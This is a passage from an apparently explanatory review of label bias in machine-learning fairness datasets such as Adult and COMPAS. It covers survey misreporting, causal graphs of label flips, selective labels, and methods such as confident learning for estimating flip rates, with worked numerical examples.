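*Examining the Black-White Earnings Differential with Administrative Records*, a Census Bureau working paper, compared the survey with tax records and found that the survey masks the size of the earnings gap between Black and white men. Kim and Tamborini (2012), in *Do Survey Data Estimate Earnings Inequality Correctly*, found something similar in the Survey of Income and Program Participation, where errors pulled reported earnings towards the average more strongly for Black men than for white men.

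Kim and Tamborini found that this shrank the racial gap substantially at lower percentiles. Workers at those percentiles earn far less than $50,000, so few of their labels would change. The steeper pull among Black men might also partly reflect worse tax records, for instance if more of their pay was off the books.

Many people do not answer questions about their earnings. In the 2019 study by Bollinger and colleagues, 22.6% of workers had at least one missing earnings answer. The racial make-up of the sample implies a rate of about 28% for Black workers and 22% for white workers. The difference by sex was smaller, at roughly 24% for men and 22% for women.

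The Census Bureau fills in missing earnings by copying those of a respondent with similar characteristics, a procedure called hot-deck imputation. Imputation can produce the wrong label even when a person's true income is far from the cut-off, which a small misreport cannot. If a lawyer who earns $150,000 declines to answer, the Bureau might copy the $45,000 earned by a lawyer who works for a charity. People whose pay is unusually high or low for their characteristics are also among the most likely not to answer, and a similar respondent's earnings are a poor estimate of theirs.

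It is unclear how many of Adult's labels this affects. Non-response is highest among the best and worst paid. It reached 32% for men in the top 1% of earners, but was about 18% for men near the percentile where Adult's cut-off fell in 1994. According to Bollinger, Hokayem and Ziliak, non-response was 12% to 15% in the 1980s and rose during the 1990s. Adult therefore probably contains fewer imputed incomes than more recent survey files.

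The evidence on benefits and pensions is more consistent. Meyer, Mittag and Wu (2024), in *Race, Ethnicity, and Measurement Error*, reviewed 18 studies that linked Census Bureau surveys to administrative records. These studies report flip rates directly, because the outcome is whether a person received a payment. The surveys missed Black and Hispanic recipients more often, and were roughly twice as likely to miss Social Security payments to people from minority groups as to white people. Such payments rarely determine whether someone's income exceeds $50,000, although a private pension could.

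### What changes when the cut-off moves

The cut-off also affects fairness results, even when every income is recorded correctly. Ding and colleagues showed this in 2021 by rebuilding Adult from the original survey, with dollar amounts in place of the yes-or-no label. They noted that a simple model trained on Adult was 85% accurate overall, but 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% for women. Since almost nine in ten people in both groups fall below $50,000, a model can be accurate for them mostly by predicting low income.

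They then raised the cut-off in steps from $6,000 to about $70,000 and trained a new model at each step. Achieving demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. A fairness method that loses little accuracy on Adult may therefore lose much more under a more typical definition of high income. High cut-offs also left too few positive cases to compare methods reliably on equal opportunity. *FETA* (2022) used the rebuilt data with a cut-off of $30,000, where Ding and colleagues' experiments had shown the most severe unfairness.

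Moving the cut-off changes what Y* means and whose income is close enough to the cut-off for a small misreport to flip their label, but it doesn't correct any errors.

Ding and colleagues also created replacement datasets from the American Community Survey, which is mandatory and goes to about 3.5 million households a year. The 2018 version of ACSIncome, the successor to Adult, has 1.66 million people. It keeps the $50,000 cut-off but offers others. At $50,000, about 37% of its labels are positive, compared with 24% in Adult. Four other tasks are to predict public health insurance coverage, moving house, employment and commuting time.

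The disparity between groups was greater in the larger, newer dataset. In the rebuilt 1994 data, a standard model correctly identified 58.0% of white high earners and 46.5% of Black high earners, a gap of 11.5 points. In ACSIncome the figures were 66.5% and 51.7%, a gap of 14.8 points. The new source also has recording errors. Like the old one, it relies on one person to answer for the household, and about 20% of its earnings answers are missing.

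### Is unequal pay a wrong label?

Fairness papers that call Adult's labels biased usually mean that women and Black people earned less than they would have without discrimination. This is a claim about the fair label, not about misreported wages or imputation.

An income label can be considered biased even when the payroll records are accurate, if it is meant to measure what a person's work is worth. Suppose an employer uses an income model to set salary offers, with past pay as a stand-in for the value of a person's work. If earlier employers underpaid women, the model will recommend low offers to women, and those offers will become the next round of training data. On this view, pay is a biased measure of the value of work in the same way that arrest is a biased measure of offending.

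This argument is persuasive for salary offers but much less so for credit. A lender wants to know whether a borrower can make the repayments, which come out of actual income. If an analyst relabels a woman who earns $46,000 as a high earner because she would have earned $54,000 without discrimination, the lender may offer her a loan that she cannot afford, and she could default.

Bias in income labels is also harder to measure than bias in arrest labels. Better records could show whether a defendant reoffended, but not what a woman would have earned without discrimination. Adult is a poor dataset for estimating those earnings because it has no measure of job performance and its label may describe a couple's income. Ding and colleagues similarly offered their own datasets for testing methods, not for studying inequality itself.

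Even researchers who want fair labels need accurate pay data first. If the survey understates the adjusted pay gap by 14%, an estimate of discrimination based on it will probably be too low.

The two aims can also conflict. Suppose the survey records 300 of 1,000 men and 110 of 1,000 women as earning more than $50,000, and better records show that it missed 15 men and 2 women. Correcting these errors widens the gap from 190 people to 203. A method that assumes equal base rates in the fair labels would instead close the gap, for example by giving each group 205 positive labels. It would have to label many women who earn less than $50,000 as earning more, and many men who earn more as earning less. That might be defensible for setting salaries, but it would make the labels less accurate as a record of income.

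## Which causal models describe how labels get flipped?

In a causal graph, each variable is a point and each arrow means that one variable directly affects another. Researchers use these graphs to state what they assume about recording errors. In the simplest graph for label bias, only a person's true outcome and group affect the recorded label. More realistic graphs show why adding race or neighbourhood to a model can make it less fair or less accurate at predicting the true outcome, even when it predicts the recorded label better.

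### The basic graph

In the basic graph, arrows run from the features X to the true label Y*, and from both Y* and the group A to the recorded label Y. Group and features may also be related, for instance through residential segregation. Because no arrow runs from X to Y, Y is independent of X given Y* and A. Flips are therefore group-dependent, and among reoffenders in the same group, arrest is equally likely whatever their age, neighbourhood or criminal record. FairPC, the hidden-variable model by Choi and colleagues, relies on the same assumption.

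Write m for a group's flip rate among true positives and f for its flip rate among true negatives. The assumption implies

P(Y=1 | X, A) = f + (1 − m − f) × P(Y*=1 | X, A).

Suppose m is 40% and f is 2% in group 1. A person with a true risk of 50% then has a recorded risk of 31%, and a person with a true risk of 20% has a recorded risk of 13.6%. Both recorded risks are too low, but they are in the right order, as they always are within a group if m + f is below 1. Comparisons between groups can be wrong. If m is 60% in group 2 and f is still 2%, a person there with a true risk of 60% has a recorded risk of 24.8%, so they look safer than the person in group 1 whose true risk is 50%.

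### When features affect the recorded label directly

Policing that varies by neighbourhood adds an arrow from X to Y. Suppose police arrest 60% of reoffenders in one neighbourhood and 30% in another. A person in the first neighbourhood has a true risk of 40%, and a person of the same race in the second has a true risk of 50%. Their recorded risks are 24% and 15%, so the person with the lower true risk has the higher recorded risk, even though both belong to the same group. Age has the same effect if officers arrest teenagers for conduct they would overlook in a man of fifty.

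Adult probably breaks the assumption too. Suppose Y* means that a person's own income exceeds $50,000. The recorded label may instead describe a couple's joint income, in which case someone who earns $30,000 and whose spouse earns $40,000 can have a positive label, while a single person with the same pay cannot. Marital status, one of the features, would then affect the label directly. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) calls this mismatch a construct gap and distinguishes it from errors in measuring the intended quantity, such as misreported wages.

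One remedy is to treat neighbourhood and age as part of the group, so that each combination has its own flip rates. But two races, ten neighbourhoods and five age bands make 100 combinations and 200 flip rates, and nobody has good estimates of even the four rates that two groups require. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) proposes a statistical model for errors that vary with the features. The model improves accuracy when analysts already know a lot about how the errors arise. Otherwise, analysts can only use it to see how much the predictions depend on their assumptions.

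The literature's terms for these cases overlap. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists uniform error, class-dependent error (where the error rate depends on the true label) and feature-dependent error, and it classes group-dependent error as a type of feature-dependent error.

### Biased labels, biased features and real disadvantage

A difference between groups in the recorded data can have at least three causes, each shown as a separate arrow in the causal graph. Some of the examples below are hypothetical.

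| Cause | Recidivism | Income | Would true labels fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased labels (an arrow into Y) | Police arrest a larger share of one group's reoffenders | Relatives understate men's pay more than women's | Yes |
| Biased features (an arrow into the recorded X) | Two past arrests reflect fewer offences in one group than in another | Relatives misreport one group's working hours | Not by themselves, though a model that also uses the group can adjust |
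| Historical disadvantage (an arrow into Y*) | Employers reject a man because of his race, and he reoffends | An employer pays a woman less because she is a woman | No, because the true label includes the effect |

Correcting flip rates deals only with biased labels. Removing the effects of historical disadvantage would require fair labels.

Recorded outcomes alone cannot show why rates differ between groups. Suppose police arrest 30% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, none wrongfully. Perhaps half of each group reoffends, and police catch 60% of the reoffenders in group 1 and 40% in group 2. Or perhaps 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 reoffend, and police catch half of the reoffenders in both. The data would be the same in either case. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes the same point about diagnoses, and recommends consulting experts or running a dedicated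 experiment.

### Outcomes that nobody could observe

If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have reoffended on release, so the label is missing rather than flipped. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gave this situation its usual name, selective labels. The people with labels are not a random sample, because judges choose whom to release based partly on things the dataset leaves out, such as how a defendant behaves in court. The paper uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. A lenient judge releases some of the people whom a strict judge would detain, and their outcomes suggest what the strict judge's detainees might have done.

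Selective labels can make a model unfair even if every observed label is correct. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) studies models that satisfy equal opportunity among people with observed outcomes but not in the whole population. Suppose two groups each have 100 loan applicants who would repay. A bank has lent to all 100 in group 1, but only to the 50 with the highest scores in group 2. Each group's cut-off is then set so that the model approves 80% of known repayers, which is 80 people in group 1 and 40 in group 2. The 50 applicants in group 2 who never received loans all score below the cut-off. The model therefore satisfies equal opportunity among known repayers, but it approves 80% of everyone who would repay in group 1 and only 40% in group 2.

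Kallus and Zhou call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt", because the bank gave a chance to doubtful applicants in group 1 but not in group 2. They proved that under certain conditions the adjusted model disadvantages the same group as the original decisions did. In a simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, the usual adjustment always set a stricter cut-off for the disadvantaged group than it would have with the full data. If analysts have some data on the whole population, they can reduce the problem by giving more weight to the kinds of people the original decisions left out.

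A missing label becomes a flipped one if the dataset codes it as negative. Chang and Wiens (2024) study this problem, which they call disparate censorship, in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*. Their motivating example is a hospital dataset that treats patients who never had a diagnostic test as healthy. If doctors test one group less often, more of that group's sick patients are labeled healthy. A recidivism dataset would have the same problem if it counted people who spent the two-year follow-up period in jail as non-recidivists. Missing and flipped labels need different remedies because an analyst can set aside labels known to be missing, but can't tell which recorded negatives are really missing labels.

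*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues) distinguishes tasks in which the decision affects the outcome from those in which it does not. Recidivism prediction is the first kind. Detention prevents some offences, so the data don't show whether a detained person would have reoffended if released. Judges may also detain people for reasons related to their risk of reoffending. Predicting income in the Adult dataset is the second kind, because the prediction doesn't change anyone's income. Errors in measuring the outcome can affect both datasets, but selective labels affect only the recidivism data.

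Decisions can also change the flip rates. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, reanalysed data from a US healthcare programme for high-risk patients, in which high medical spending stood in for medical need:

| Patients | False positive rate of the spending label | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled in the programme | 64% | 13% |
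| Not enrolled | 37% | 39% |

They suggest that enrolled patients had higher costs because they were supervised more closely. The programme also chose patients with high predicted spending, which may explain part of the difference. Supervision could have a similar effect after a court case. If a judge releases one defendant with regular drug tests and another without, the first is more likely to be caught using drugs. The basic graph would then need an arrow from the judge's decision to Y, and separate flip rates for each kind of release.

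Research on selective labels continues. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes new methods by Ben-Michael and co-authors for evaluating a proposed system with data collected under the old one, and a test of them in criminal justice. These methods address missing outcomes, a different problem from undetected crimes by released people.

### When a recorded label can stand in for the true one

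In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) ask which causal graphs allow an analyst to check calibration across groups without the true label. They distinguish recorded labels that are effects of the true outcome, as arrest is an effect of offending, from those that are causes of it. Income is a cause if a lender uses it as a proxy for repayment, because it affects whether a borrower can repay.

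| Graph | The recorded label is unbiased if | What follows for calibration across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Y* causes Y | Y is independent of A given Y* | A model calibrated on Y* is also calibrated on Y |
| Y causes Y* | Y* is independent of A given Y | A model calibrated on Y is also calibrated on Y* |

Arrest would be an unbiased label if reoffenders were equally likely to be arrested in both groups, and non-reoffenders were also equally likely to be arrested in both groups. Income would be an unbiased stand-in for repayment if borrowers with the same income repaid at the same rate in both groups, but biased if one group had less family wealth to fall back on.

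Mhasawade and colleagues say that reasoning in the opposite direction needs further assumptions, for instance that the recorded label is informative enough. When both labels are yes-or-no, the formula for the basic graph shows that these assumptions are mild. For people with risk score S it becomes

P(Y=1 | S, A) = f + (1 − m − f) × P(Y*=1 | S, A).

If m and f are the same in both groups and do not add up to 1, the left side is equal across groups exactly when the right side is. This holds even if errors are frequent, but frequent errors make miscalibration harder to see. With m at 50% and f at 10%, a 20-point gap in true risk appears as an 8-point gap in the records. In simulations by Mhasawade and colleagues, the violation also looked smaller when they measured it with a noisier label.

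If the flip rates differ between groups, a model calibrated to the recorded labels is normally not calibrated to the true ones. Suppose police arrest 60% of reoffenders in group 1 and 40% in group 2, and arrest nobody by mistake. Among people whose score corresponds to a 24% chance of arrest, the true risk of reoffending is 40% in group 1 and 60% in group 2. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, proved a result of this kind for models that satisfy fairness criteria on biased labels.

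All of this assumes that features affect the recorded label Y only through the true label Y*, or, when Y causes Y*, that they affect Y* only through Y. Mhasawade and colleagues make that assumption throughout, so their rules do not cover policing that varies by neighbourhood.

### Why adding race can widen the gap

A common remedy for miscalibration is to add group membership to the model's features. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) found in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* that this removes the incentive for a model to introduce unfairness beyond what its labels contain, provided the model's measure of error meets certain conditions. But adding group membership can do harm when the labels themselves are biased.

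Mhasawade and colleagues used 48,784 patient-years of artificial records that mimic real health insurance data. They treated the number of chronic conditions as an unbiased label for health and spending as a biased one, because Black patients have had less access to care. A model that predicted spending without using race was miscalibrated on both. At the same score, white patients spent more and Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race almost eliminated the difference in spending but increased the difference in chronic conditions. Because Black patients spend less, the model that used race gave them lower scores than equally ill white patients.

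Including race as a feature may also leave an existing gap between groups. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues (2023) trained a model that used race to predict doctors' diagnoses of diabetes, then compared its scores with a measure that also counted blood tests. The model underestimated risk for every group, but most for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

To detect the problem, Mhasawade and colleagues needed a second label they could assume was unbiased. Chronic conditions are a plausible choice for health, although people with less access to doctors may also have fewer recorded diagnoses. COMPAS has no obvious equivalent, because convictions and later arrests also depend on policing.

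### When leaving out a feature improves accuracy

Neighbourhood poses a similar problem even for an analyst who cares only about accuracy. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* recommends leaving out a feature if, given the other features, its correlations with the recorded label and the true label have opposite signs.

To see why, let Z be the feature in question and X the others. Train one model on X alone and another on X and Z, both to predict Y, and measure each model's average squared error in predicting Y*. The theorem behind the rule can be written as

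error with Z − error without Z = V − 2C.

V is how much the larger model's score varies among people with the same X, and it is positive if Z changes any scores. C is the covariance between that score and Y* among the same people, and it is negative if people with higher scores tend to have lower true outcomes. If C is zero or negative, the expression is positive and adding Z makes the predictions worse. Adding Z improves the predictions only if C exceeds half of V.

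Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel illustrate this with a graph of past and future offending, past and future arrests, and the level of policing in a person's neighbourhood. The graph can represent all three causes of group differences: policing raises future arrests (a biased label), it raises past arrests (a biased feature), and an optional arrow lets neighbourhood affect offending itself.

Past arrests are a collider, a variable with two separate causes, here offending and policing. Fixing the value of a collider links its causes, so the same arrest record suggests fewer offences in a heavily policed area. Among people with equal past arrests, heavier policing therefore goes with more future arrests but less future crime.

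In the main illustration, every variable has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the other links all have a strength of 0.4. When neighbourhood has no influence on offending, the model's equations give policing a covariance of 0.31 with future arrests and −0.064 with future offending, given past arrests. The signs differ, so the rule applies. The typical error in predicting offending is about 0.99 without neighbourhood and 1.07 with it. The model that includes neighbourhood is therefore less accurate than predicting the average for everyone, which would give an error of 1.

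The rule can keep a feature even when dropping it would make the model more accurate. As the effect of neighbourhood on offending increases from zero, the signs stop differing at about 0.09, but the same equations imply that the smaller model remains more accurate until about 0.38. Leaving neighbourhood out could therefore improve accuracy even if it has a real effect on offending.

### The arrest data and the health data

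The study's test on real data covers 25,918 felony arrests of Black and non-Hispanic white people in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Only the larger model could use whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The researchers simulated actual reoffending with the formula

P(Y*=1) = logistic(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ),

where the logistic function turns any number into a probability, Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 elsewhere, and ρ is the assumed link between district and offending among people of the same age and record. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the formula gives a 43% chance of reoffending outside such a district. Inside one, the chance is 21% if ρ is −1 and 67% if ρ is 1.

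They tried values of ρ from −2 to 2 and measured how often each model ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender. The smaller model did better when ρ was negative, and the larger model did better when ρ was sufficiently positive. The collider argument is a reason to expect a negative ρ, but a strong effect of neighbourhood on crime could make it positive. The data can't show which sign is correct, so the experiment shows which model ranks better under each assumption, but not whether real risk tools should drop neighbourhood.

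The study's health example is better evidence, because the data include a direct measure of need. The researchers used the same artificial insurance records as Mhasawade and colleagues to train two models to predict spending, one with 150 features and one with 128, which left out past spending and demographic variables. They checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. For every programme size they tried, the smaller model enrolled more of these patients and more Black patients.

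More features do help when the label errors are unrelated to any of them, because the extra information then improves predictions of both the true outcome and the recorded one.

### Restricting a model to relevant features

The opposite-signs rule requires an analyst to know the sign of a correlation with an unobserved outcome. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) suggest a more practical approach: asking experts which factors should matter and giving the model only those factors.

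The researchers tested it on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. They then created biased labels by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of b points, with some random variation. Models usually receive documents as embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that summarise a text. The researchers left gender out of the features, but a model could still infer it from the embeddings almost perfectly. After they removed names, pronouns and similar cues, the model could still tell which was which 81% of the time when given a random man and a random woman.

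For labels whose errors depend only on the group, they proved that

model's bias = bias when trained on true labels + (difference in label error between groups) × (how strongly the features reveal the group).

Here, bias means the average change in score when the same application appears to come from a man instead of a woman. The model trained on the true scores favoured women by 0.67 points, and the last factor in the formula, which multiplies the difference in label errors, was 0.912. If b is 1, the label errors differ by 2 points, so the bias is −0.67 + 2 × 0.912, or about 1.15 points in favour of men. When b reached 2.5, admitting the top fifth of applicants let in almost no women.

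The alternative was to have a language model score every application on a rubric of 396 items, such as grades in particular courses, seniority at work and the strength of recommendation letters. Models trained on these items had almost no bias at any value of b, and they selected the most balanced and best-qualified classes of any method compared. They predicted the biased scores less accurately than the embedding models did, but the true scores more accurately.

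The test favours the rubric in one respect, because the researchers developed the rubric with the programme's admissions staff, whose scores also served as the truth. The rubric was therefore likely to contain most of what determined those scores. Isley and colleagues warn that biased labels can still distort the weight of a legitimate item. If women do more public service, labels biased against women may lead a model to give public service too little weight.

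The formula suggests that deleting the sex column from Adult would achieve little, because other columns reveal sex, including one that identifies husbands and wives. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that label bias caused the most unfairness in datasets whose features strongly reveal the group, including Adult. A rubric for recidivism would be harder to write than one for admissions, because most experts would want it to include past offending, which is usually measured by past arrests, and those also depend on policing.

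## Can flip rates be estimated from the recorded labels?

Recorded labels put an upper limit on a group's flip rates, but any rates from zero up to that limit fit the data equally well. Choosing among them requires an extra assumption or extra data. Most estimators assume that the features almost determine the true label. This assumption is reasonable for photographs of cats and dogs, only partly reasonable for income, and unreasonable for reoffending.

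### Why the data fit many flip rates

Take one group with group-dependent flips, and let m and f again be its flip rates among true positives and true negatives. Among people with the same features, let t be the share who are true positives and r the share whose recorded label is positive. The recorded positives are the true positives that the data get right, t × (1 − m), plus the true negatives that the data get wrong, (1 − t) × f. Their sum is the formula for the basic causal graph in shorter notation:

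r = f + (1 − m − f) × t.

The same equation links the recorded and true base rates of the whole group.

An analyst can estimate r by training a model on the recorded labels. Suppose r runs from 0.1 for the safest people to 0.8 for the riskiest, with a mean of 0.4. Solving for t under different flip rates gives:

| m | f | Range of true probabilities | True base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 to 0.80 | 0.40 |
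| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 to 1 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.125 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.78 | 0.33 |

Every row reproduces the recorded data exactly. A larger sample would measure r more precisely but would not show which row is correct. The data rule out only an m above 0.2 or an f above 0.1, which would push some true probabilities above 1 or below 0. Two groups with identical records could therefore have true base rates of 33% and 50%. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) calls this the partial identifiability problem. A model that treats the true label as a hidden variable, usually fitted with the EM algorithm, has the same problem. Instead of estimating the flip rates, researchers can check which conclusions hold for every plausible rate.

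Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* that people within one group can be ranked without knowing the flip rates. The rates are needed to compare groups.

### Cases whose true label is certain

Suppose the group includes some people who are certain to be true positives and others who are certain to be true negatives. The literature calls them anchor points. Setting t to 1 in the equation gives r = 1 − m, and setting it to 0 gives r = f, so

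- f = lowest r
- m = 1 − highest r
- true base rate = (mean r − lowest r) / (highest r − lowest r).

In the example, f is 0.1, m is 0.2 and the base rate is 0.43. The analyst doesn't have to know in advance who the anchor points are. If anchor points exist, they are the people with the most extreme values of r, as *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) explains.

Menon and colleagues say the model must be flexible, because a simple logistic regression can predict values close to 0 or 1 whatever the flip rates are. They also advise finding the extremes of r in a fresh sample and using the 1st and 99th percentiles, since a single odd case can distort a minimum or maximum.

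They tested the method by flipping labels in standard datasets. The estimates were only slightly biased at low flip rates and more scattered at high ones. On a spam dataset with 20% of positives and 40% of negatives flipped, a classifier that used the estimated rates had an error rate of 10.8%, against 10.3% for one that used the actual rates. But this dataset was an easy case, because its features nearly determined which emails were spam and anchor points were therefore plentiful. Without any flips, the classifier's error rate was 6.5%. In *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, by contrast, Wang, Liu and Levy (2021) trained a model on the original COMPAS labels, and it was wrong for about 35% of people.

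Reoffending is hard to predict even with perfect records. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) separates this uncertainty about the outcome from the further uncertainty that recording errors add. The anchor-point formulas cannot separate them. If nobody is certain to reoffend, the formula for m gives

estimated m = m + (1 − m − f) × (1 − highest t),

which is always too high. Suppose police arrest half of all reoffenders in two groups and nobody by mistake. The riskiest people have a 90% chance of reoffending in group 1 and a 70% chance in group 2, so the highest r is 45% in group 1 and 35% in group 2. The estimates of m are then 55% and 65%, which suggests a ten-point label bias where there is none.

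Income data have better candidates for anchor points. Adult lists capital gains, and someone with $90,000 of gains almost certainly has an income above $50,000. But misreporting rarely flips a label so far from the cut-off, so the estimate of m would probably be too low.

*Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* weakens the anchor-point assumption by choosing the tightest set of flip rates that fits the data. This can help when there are many classes. With a yes-or-no label, however, the tightest fit runs from the lowest r to the highest, which gives the same flip rates as assuming anchor points.

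### One-way flips, clean labels and outside surveys

If police never arrest the wrong person, f is zero and only m is unknown. In the example, m could still be anything from 0 to 0.2, and the true base rate anything from 0.40 to 0.50. The assumption narrows the range, but the analyst also needs a case that is certain to be positive or an outside estimate of m. One-way flips are a fair approximation for arrests if Y* means any new offence, but a worse one if Y* means a particular crime. They describe income poorly because people both overstate and understate their pay, and imputation can err in either direction.

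The most direct way to estimate flip rates is to collect clean labels. Suppose confidential interviews identify 200 reoffenders in each group, and 40% of them have no arrest on file. Then m is about 40%, with a margin of error of about 7 points for each group and 10 points for the difference between groups. Detecting a modest bias would take many more interviews. The people interviewed must also resemble the rest of their group and tell the truth.

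*Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018) offers a method for clean cases that have no recorded label. It trains a model on the cases that do have recorded labels, then averages the model's predictions over the clean cases in each true class. This assumes that, among people with the same features, the recorded label carries no further information about the true one. The paper proves that this holds if the features determine the true label. Otherwise the error can be large. Suppose half of all defendants reoffend, police arrest 60% of reoffenders and nobody else, and no feature helps to predict either outcome. The model predicts a 30% chance of arrest for everyone, including the known reoffenders, so the method estimates m at 70% when it is 40%.

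Tax records can serve as nearly clean labels for income, although they also contain errors. The Adult dataset can't be linked to them because it has no names or other identifiers.

Outside surveys can supply a rough value for m, subject to the same problems of place and definition as the arrest surveys. The recorded data can be used to limit how large m could be. In the corrected COMPAS file, 55% of Black defendants and 49% of white defendants with a medium or high score had a new arrest. If flips are group-dependent, at most 45% of Black reoffenders and 51% of white reoffenders can be hidden. These limits seem too low if reoffending includes drug use, since the national survey found that police arrest very few users. The more likely explanation is that the flip rate varies with a person's features, though police may watch defendants more closely than they watch the general public.

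### How confident learning works

Confident learning is a method for finding labels that contradict a model's confident predictions. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) combined several earlier techniques into a general form of the method.

1. Train a model on the recorded labels and predict the chance of rearrest for each person, using only models that did not see that person in training.
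2. Set a threshold for each label. Suppose people with a new arrest have an average predicted chance of 55%. Anyone at or above 55% then counts as a confident positive. Suppose the average for people without an arrest is 30%. Anyone at or below 30% then counts as a confident negative. The method leaves out people in between.
3. Count the confident cases by recorded label, then scale each row up to its recorded total:

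| Recorded label | Confident positives | Confident negatives | Scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested (400) | 200 | 50 | 320 positive, 80 negative |
| Not rearrested (600) | 100 | 300 | 150 positive, 450 negative |

4. Calculate the flip rates. The estimated number of true positives is 320 + 150 = 470, of whom 150 have a negative label, so m is 32%. By the same reasoning, f is 80 out of 530, or 15%.
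5. Remove the 150 people whose labels contradict a confident prediction (50 with an arrest and 100 without), give the remaining cases weights that make up for the loss, and train a new model.

All the labels in this example could be correct. Of the 300 confident positives, 200 have a new arrest. If people like them have a two-in-three chance of reoffending, a third will not reoffend, and their negative labels are right. Confident learning would still count those 100 labels as errors.

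The method's guarantees don't cover this situation. Northcutt and colleagues proved that it finds every label error if flips depend only on the true class and everyone in the same true class has the same predicted probabilities. The guarantee still holds if the model's predictions are somewhat wrong, as long as the errors don't move anyone across a threshold. *Learning with Confident Examples* (2017), which describes a two-class forerunner of the method, also considers a weaker condition, in which everyone whose true label is positive scores higher than everyone whose true label is negative. For recidivism, the model would have to rank every future reoffender above everyone else.

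Images come much closer to meeting these conditions. Northcutt and colleagues deliberately changed labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. With 20% of the labels wrong, the method found 86% of the errors, and 67% of the labels it flagged were wrong. With 40% wrong, cleaning the data raised a model's accuracy from 60.2% to 86.7%. They also ran the method on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, without adding any errors, and had people check 500 of the labels it flagged. The checkers found a real problem in 58% of cases, though some of these were photographs that fitted several categories or categories that overlapped.

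Nobody can tell from a defendant's age and criminal record whether he reoffended, whereas a person can tell whether a photograph shows a missile by looking at it.

### Separate estimates for each group

The original method assumes the same flip rates for everyone, so several teams have adapted it to label bias. Wang and colleagues calculated separate thresholds and flip rates for each group. They flipped training labels at rates between 10% and 55%, and used the estimated rates to correct the training loss.

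On Adult, the corrected model was 81.2% accurate with the actual flip rates but only 76.0% accurate with the estimated ones, about the same as with no correction. The largest gap between men's and women's true or false positive rates fell from 8.4 points to about 1.4. This reduction is unimpressive because a model that predicted low income for everyone would have no gap and would also be about 76% accurate. On COMPAS, using estimated rates barely changed accuracy with two racial groups, but reduced it from 65.7% to 58.8% with four groups defined by race and sex. Wang and colleagues conclude that the estimates work well, which seems too generous given the drops in accuracy on both datasets.

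They also ran the method on the original labels, with no flips added. The gap between groups shrank on COMPAS and grew on Adult, and they suggest that the COMPAS labels may contain more human bias. This is weak evidence because they measured the gap with the recorded labels, and because confident learning can report flips in an error-free dataset if the outcomes are hard to predict.

In *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023) trained a separate model for each group, because the features may relate to the outcome differently in each. They then removed people from the data if their label contradicted a confident prediction by their group's model.

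One simulation used 10,000 artificial cases with two features, and 70% of the cases were in a majority group. In the minority, 40% of truly positive cases and 5% of truly negative cases had the wrong label. In the majority, the rates were 5% and 20%. The proposed method found more of the errors than ordinary confident learning did, and a larger share of the labels it flagged were actually wrong. Ordinary confident learning left the minority's positives with a higher flip rate than removing cases at random would have.

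This test also favours the method. The features separate the true classes so well that the best possible model would misclassify only about 2% of the minority group and 4% of the majority group if both classes were equally common.

Their other experiment, on online posts about young adults and seniors, is more informative because the label errors were not artificial. The recorded label came from a single question about whether a post was hate speech, and a more careful measure with eight components stood in for the true label. The group-wise method found more of the wrong labels than ordinary confident learning, with similar precision, and left fewer hateful posts labeled as not hateful in both groups. As with photographs, though, most of what determines the true label is in the post itself.

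In *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) also train one model per group but apply each model to everyone. They remove people whose labels contradict a confident prediction by either model. They also lower the thresholds so that correctly labeled people from under-represented groups are less likely to be removed. Before averaging, they replace each predicted probability p with log(1 + p + p²/2), which turns 0.9 into 0.84 but leaves 0.3 almost unchanged, and then subtract a margin. On artificial data with 40% flips, the lower thresholds reduced the error rate from 3.6% to 0.9%.

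They then flipped labels in Adult and COMPAS, changing 20% or 40% of negatives to positive in the advantaged group and the same share of positives to negative in the disadvantaged group. The gap in the table is the difference in true positive rates.

| Dataset and flips | Ordinary confident learning: error | Gap | Zhang and colleagues: error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 20% | 22.6% | 17 points | 15.8% | 12 points |
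| Adult, 40% | 25.1% | 24 | 16.8% | 15 |
| COMPAS, 20% | 32.7% | 20 | 30.8% | 15 |
| COMPAS, 40% | 49.8% | 19 | 31.9% | 17 |

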